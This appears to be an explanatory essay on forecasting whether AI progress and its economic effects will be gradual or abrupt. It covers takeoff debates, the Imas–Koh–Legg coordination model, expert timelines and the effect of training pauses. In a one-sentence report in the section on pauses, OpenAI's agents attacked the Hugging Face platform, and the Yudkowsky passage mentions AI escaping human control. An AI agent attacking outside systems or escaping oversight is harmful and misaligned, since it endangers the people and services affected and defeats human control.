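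Companies have begun to release some of the missing data. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published data in November 2026 on how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. It changes smoothly and has no pass mark, which avoids some of the problems with benchmarks. Outsiders would still need to know the compute behind each model to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs. Perplexity also doesn't capture what a model learns in later training, which may matter more for its usefulness in research.

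### Signs in the wider economy

The economist William Nordhaus instead looked in economic statistics for signs of a coming acceleration. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he modelled an economy in which growth rises without limit once information technology can easily replace other inputs, including labour. Well before growth explodes in such an economy, productivity should grow faster and faster, and the owners of capital should receive a rising share of income. Nordhaus tested for several such signs and concluded that a singularity was not near.

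His data end before ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show the effects of generative AI. A survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and others (2026), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, gives some idea of how the productivity test might turn out now. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, which is less than half a per cent a year and far from explosive growth.

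Executives may be slow to notice gains, and their forecasts could be wrong. Nordhaus's tests would also be late to detect an acceleration that began inside AI laboratories, because research and software are only a small part of the economy.

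## Forecasting gradual and abrupt change

Forecasters cannot yet tell from the data whether a shift is coming, so they rely heavily on arguments about how inventions arrive and spread. Some of the best-known AI forecasts seem to contradict each other but predict different things. One may predict what the best AI system will be able to do, and another how much the economy will produce.

### Why change could be gradual

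*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their whole factories, which most did only much later.

Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as language models, and companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. People then start to use the products, and eventually users and their organisations adapt to them. Benchmarks measure only the first stage. Progress in that stage can be very fast while the later stages, which depend on habits, laws and budgets, move at their usual pace.

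Firms' current use of AI offers some support for this. Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn't triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) describes research by Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School, who found that AI could automate or assist with 41 per cent of work tasks, but that only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed. Fuller expects this to be temporary because cheaper and more specialised AI agents are coming.

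In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a critical point in AI development. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was impossible to miss and had immediate effects. They expect no such moment for AGI because an AI system's effects depend on what people build around it. They therefore think people could identify the first AGI only in retrospect.

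Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They found it strange that some readers adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them, since one product is weak evidence about the long-term path of AI. Their thesis is mainly about adoption, so a series of impressive models would not refute it either.

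Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that AI capability is unlikely to jump. Many groups compete to build valuable AI, so before anyone builds a system that transforms the world, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that changes it slightly less. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now, so even a slow takeoff would involve faster growth in world output than any in history.

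### Why it could be abrupt

In *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, replies that people can nearly always find a smooth curve after the event, but forecasters can rarely use such curves to predict when an important ability will appear. He notes that human brains resemble chimpanzee brains and are about three times as large, yet only humans build rockets. Christiano answers that evolution did not select for rocket engineering, whereas AI companies deliberately look for useful abilities at every step and would find the weaker versions first.

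Yudkowsky also thinks economic output would give little warning. Regulation and slow institutions could keep AI out of sectors such as housing and medicine, so growth might barely change before someone builds a system powerful enough to escape human control.

The two men did find a question on which their forecasts differed. Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This result would raise an undecided person's confidence in Yudkowsky's view from 50 to about 67 per cent. But it is better evidence of fast progress than of abrupt progress, because a Google DeepMind system had reached silver-medal standard a year earlier, and that system fits Christiano's description of a slightly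 worse version quite well.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its case for abrupt change on AI speeding up AI research. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI systems take over coding and then the rest of AI research, going from expert programming to superintelligence within about a year. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, AI would go from tasks that take a person one working day to tasks that take a working year in slightly under three years (eight doublings), compared with more than four years at the average pace from 2019 to 2025. Even the faster pace is a steady trend, so the abruptness in the group's scenario has to come from feedback that strengthens later.

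### Two thresholds for the economy

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) argues that forecasters have been measuring the wrong thing, because benchmarks test one AI system at a time while firms compete as groups of workers. Its model therefore separates competence (skill at tasks) from coordination (the ability to work well with others).

In their example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm needs both skills, and the weaker one limits its performance, so overall competence is measured by the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is only 1.8 for each person alone. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 4 on each would beat every individual but lose to a team that coordinated equally well. A forecaster who compared the AI only with individuals would predict its takeover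 of the market too early.

Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully grow. Larger firms divide work more finely but lose more time and information in handovers. With the values in the example, output per worker is highest at a size of

m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination of the firm's workers, human or AI. The last column follows from the same equations.

| Coordination (c) | Best firm size | Output per worker at that size, for a competence of 1 |
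|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1.00 | No limit | Approaches 5.8 |

When c is above 1, each extra copy of an AI system makes the others more productive, however many there already are. One giant AI firm can then undercut all smaller ones. Imas and colleagues call such AI "supercooperative" and describe the change at c = 1 as a phase transition.

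The paper proves that this threshold is sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large market. In a real market, crossing the threshold would change little at first. At c = 1.01, a firm that was already large would have to grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ to double its output per worker. At c = 1.1, it would have to grow by a factor of about 1,000. The paper also notes that regulation, limited capacity and competition between AI providers would probably prevent a single firm from taking over.

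Jobs can disappear suddenly well before that threshold. In one of the paper's examples, AI scores 4 on both skills, and a worker costs as much as a copy of the AI. All twelve coders and writers have jobs until AI coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones and all twelve lose their jobs. By the model's equations, raising coordination from 0.84 to 0.86 makes AI only 5 per cent more productive. In another example, people and AI work in the same firm, which gradually reduces its human specialists from 4.6 to zero as AI slowly gets better at tasks.

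The sudden case is a problem for Christiano's argument because the slightly worse version exists but has almost no effect on employment while human firms are still cheaper. Early planes likewise had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until they had the range. A whole economy could still change smoothly. If 100 industries had thresholds spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, and coordination rose by 0.02 a year, ten industries would tip each year for a decade.

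In the model, competition always selects the mix of firms that produces the largest total gain under current conditions, regardless of the past, so this tipping does not involve two stable states. If AI became more expensive again, the human firms would return. Real firms that had lost their staff and customers might not return, but the model does not include this possibility.

Current AI seems to be far below the coordination threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Ord (2026) implying that ten times as many agents produce only about three to five times as much. They think this understates the value of AI teams, because teams also finish sooner. They stress that their scenarios are not forecasts, and they call for benchmarks that measure how output grows as more copies of the same AI work together.

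In a summary of the work, Imas writes that the effects will probably show up in wages before they reach employment or market structure. In the paper's example, AI that merely matches the average person reduces specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90 while everyone keeps a job. A forecaster who watched only unemployment would miss the fall in wages.

### Where the forecasts differ

| Position | AI capability | The economy | What would count against it |
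|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | May improve quickly, with no critical point | Changes over decades | Many industries reorganise within a few years of a new capability |
| Christiano | Improves quickly but without large jumps | Grows very fast before the most powerful AI arrives | A system far ahead of all earlier ones appears while growth is still normal |
| Yudkowsky | May jump | May hardly change beforehand | Years of very fast growth driven by weaker AI |
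| AI Futures Project | Accelerates once AI does AI research | Follows later | AI does most AI research and the pace does not rise |
| Imas and colleagues | Competence and coordination improve separately | Depends on which one improves | AI teams coordinate far better and firms stay the same |

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Yudkowsky about almost everything, but both sides would expect economic growth to look fairly normal for the next few years. Normal growth therefore doesn't favor either side over the other. It is weak evidence against Christiano's view, and would become stronger evidence if AI systems took over much more skilled work and growth still did not rise.

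Slow adoption matters less for AI research than for the rest of the economy, because an AI company can use a new model internally on the day it finishes training, without waiting for hospitals or regulators. Whether that leads to runaway progress depends on how strongly better AI speeds up AI research. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September 2026 that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure corresponds to the loop gain, the gain is 0.1 to 0.2, and feedback makes progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the gain at 0.6.

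METR's figures for Anthropic, though uncertain, fit Naam's estimate poorly. They imply that AI assistance alone has made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast (80 per cent of the rise to 1.9 times), which means a gain of roughly 0.4. Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

### What experts expect

Published forecasts of AGI are decades apart, partly because they define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. To count as AGI in the survey, AI has to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median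 superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) expects it in 2047.

In July 2026, the typical prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus was that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028 and a more demanding version in October 2032. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has said AGI could emerge within five years, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) mentions a survey in which about 40 per cent of researchers who actively use AI expected it to carry out whole research projects without human direction by 2030, though researchers who don't use AI may be less optimistic.

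None of these dates shows whether change will be abrupt. Two forecasters could both choose 2047 even if one expects steady progress until then and the other expects two decades of little progress followed by a jump.

On 13 July 2026, economists published a four-sentence joint statement, "We Must Act Now", which warns that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it by that date, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

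The statement gives no probabilities, and The Decoder notes that it also omits specific policies and timelines, so people with very different forecasts could sign it. One signatory, Daron Acemoglu, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. Another, Tom Cunningham of METR, said "we are driving in fog". The statement is good evidence that leading economists take the possibility of a large, fast change seriously, but not that they consider it likely.

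### How pauses change a forecast

Forecasting from a fitted doubling time means assuming that companies will keep training models as they did in the past. That assumption began to fail in 2026. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September, it paused training of its latest models after further incidents, the Associated Press reported.

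The simplest way to correct a forecast for a pause is to shift the curve later by the length of the pause. If capability doubles every four months and all progress stops for two months, each later milestone arrives two months late, and capability on any date after the pause is about 29 per cent lower than it would have been.

Algorithms may keep improving while training is paused. If they continue to become three times as efficient each year during a six-month pause, the first model trained afterwards would be about 1.7 times as efficient to train as the last one before it. On a chart of released models, this would look like a stall followed by a jump, even though research had been steady. If only one company pauses, its rivals may keep the overall record on trend.

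Pauses may also be more likely when progress is fast, because more capable systems can cause worse accidents. Pauses would then act as negative feedback, and a forecaster who treated them as random delays would overestimate the chance of runaway growth. Competition could weaken this effect by pushing companies to resume early.

### Forecasting when a shift is possible

A good forecast has to allow for an abrupt shift even if the trend has held so far. If the chance of a shift is 5 per cent each year, the chance of at least one within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A forecaster who always extends the trend still has about a 60 per cent chance of a perfect record for the decade, so a good record is weak evidence that the method is safe.

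Quiet years are also weak evidence that there is no risk. Suppose a forecaster is 50 per cent sure that this 5 per cent risk exists, and otherwise thinks there is none. After ten years without a shift, that belief should fall only to about 37 per cent:

0.5 × 0.60/(0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5) ≈ 0.37

It would take 43 quiet years to bring it below 10 per cent. If the risk rises as AI improves, early quiet years are even less reassuring.

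The 5 per cent also needs justifying. The large jumps in AI Impacts' history of technology work out to a chance of only about 0.1 per cent a year for each trend. Those jumps differ from the shifts in this example, but a figure 50 times higher still needs a specific reason, such as evidence that the research loop is close to its threshold.

A single number is often a poor way to forecast change that could be gradual or abrupt. Suppose an index has an 80 per cent chance of reaching 110 and a 20 per cent chance of reaching 300. The mean is 148, which matches neither outcome. A forecast of 148 would be off by 61 points on average, whereas a forecast of 110 would be off by 38. But a forecast of 110 leaves out the outcome that may matter most for planning. Giving both outcomes with their probabilities is more useful.

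Forecasters can also combine methods, since each answers a different question.

| Method | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Predicts the near future of a series with many comparable readings | Shows neither the date of a jump nor where it would lead |
| Structural model, built from equations for the feedback loops | Shows which conditions would create a threshold and what to measure | Often depends on values that nobody has measured |
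| Scenarios | Help people prepare for outcomes with no past record | Often have no probabilities, and a vivid story can seem likelier than it is |

According to the Harvard Gazette, Elmendorf, Dynan and Sheiner (2026) set out four scenarios, ranging from moderately faster growth with few job losses to much faster growth with persistently high unemployment, and declined to say how likely each one is. Elmendorf believes that AI's effects on the labour market so far are very weak predictors of what will happen in five to fifteen years. If he is right, extending today's employment trend that far would be little better than guessing, and a government could learn more by checking whether its unemployment insurance would cope in each scenario.

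Over short periods, extrapolating a simple trend should still give better forecasts than a structural model. If the yearly risk of an abrupt shift is 5 per cent, a one-year forecast has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding one, and few structural models of AI are precise enough to improve on the trend. In Burtsev's scenarios, for example, the time to human-level AI ranges from 4.5 to 24 years. A trend also deserves more trust if it has predicted data that the analyst did not use to fit it, and if the spending, chips and staff behind it are likely to keep growing as before.

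Forecasters can make a bigger mistake by choosing the wrong trend than by ignoring an abrupt shift. Fits to real data have produced doubling times for METR's time horizon of both four months and 196 days. At the faster rate, the horizon grows eightfold in one year and about 500-fold in three. At the slower rate, it grows about 3.6-fold and 48-fold over the same periods. The roughly tenfold difference after three years is larger than many of the jumps that forecasters worry about.
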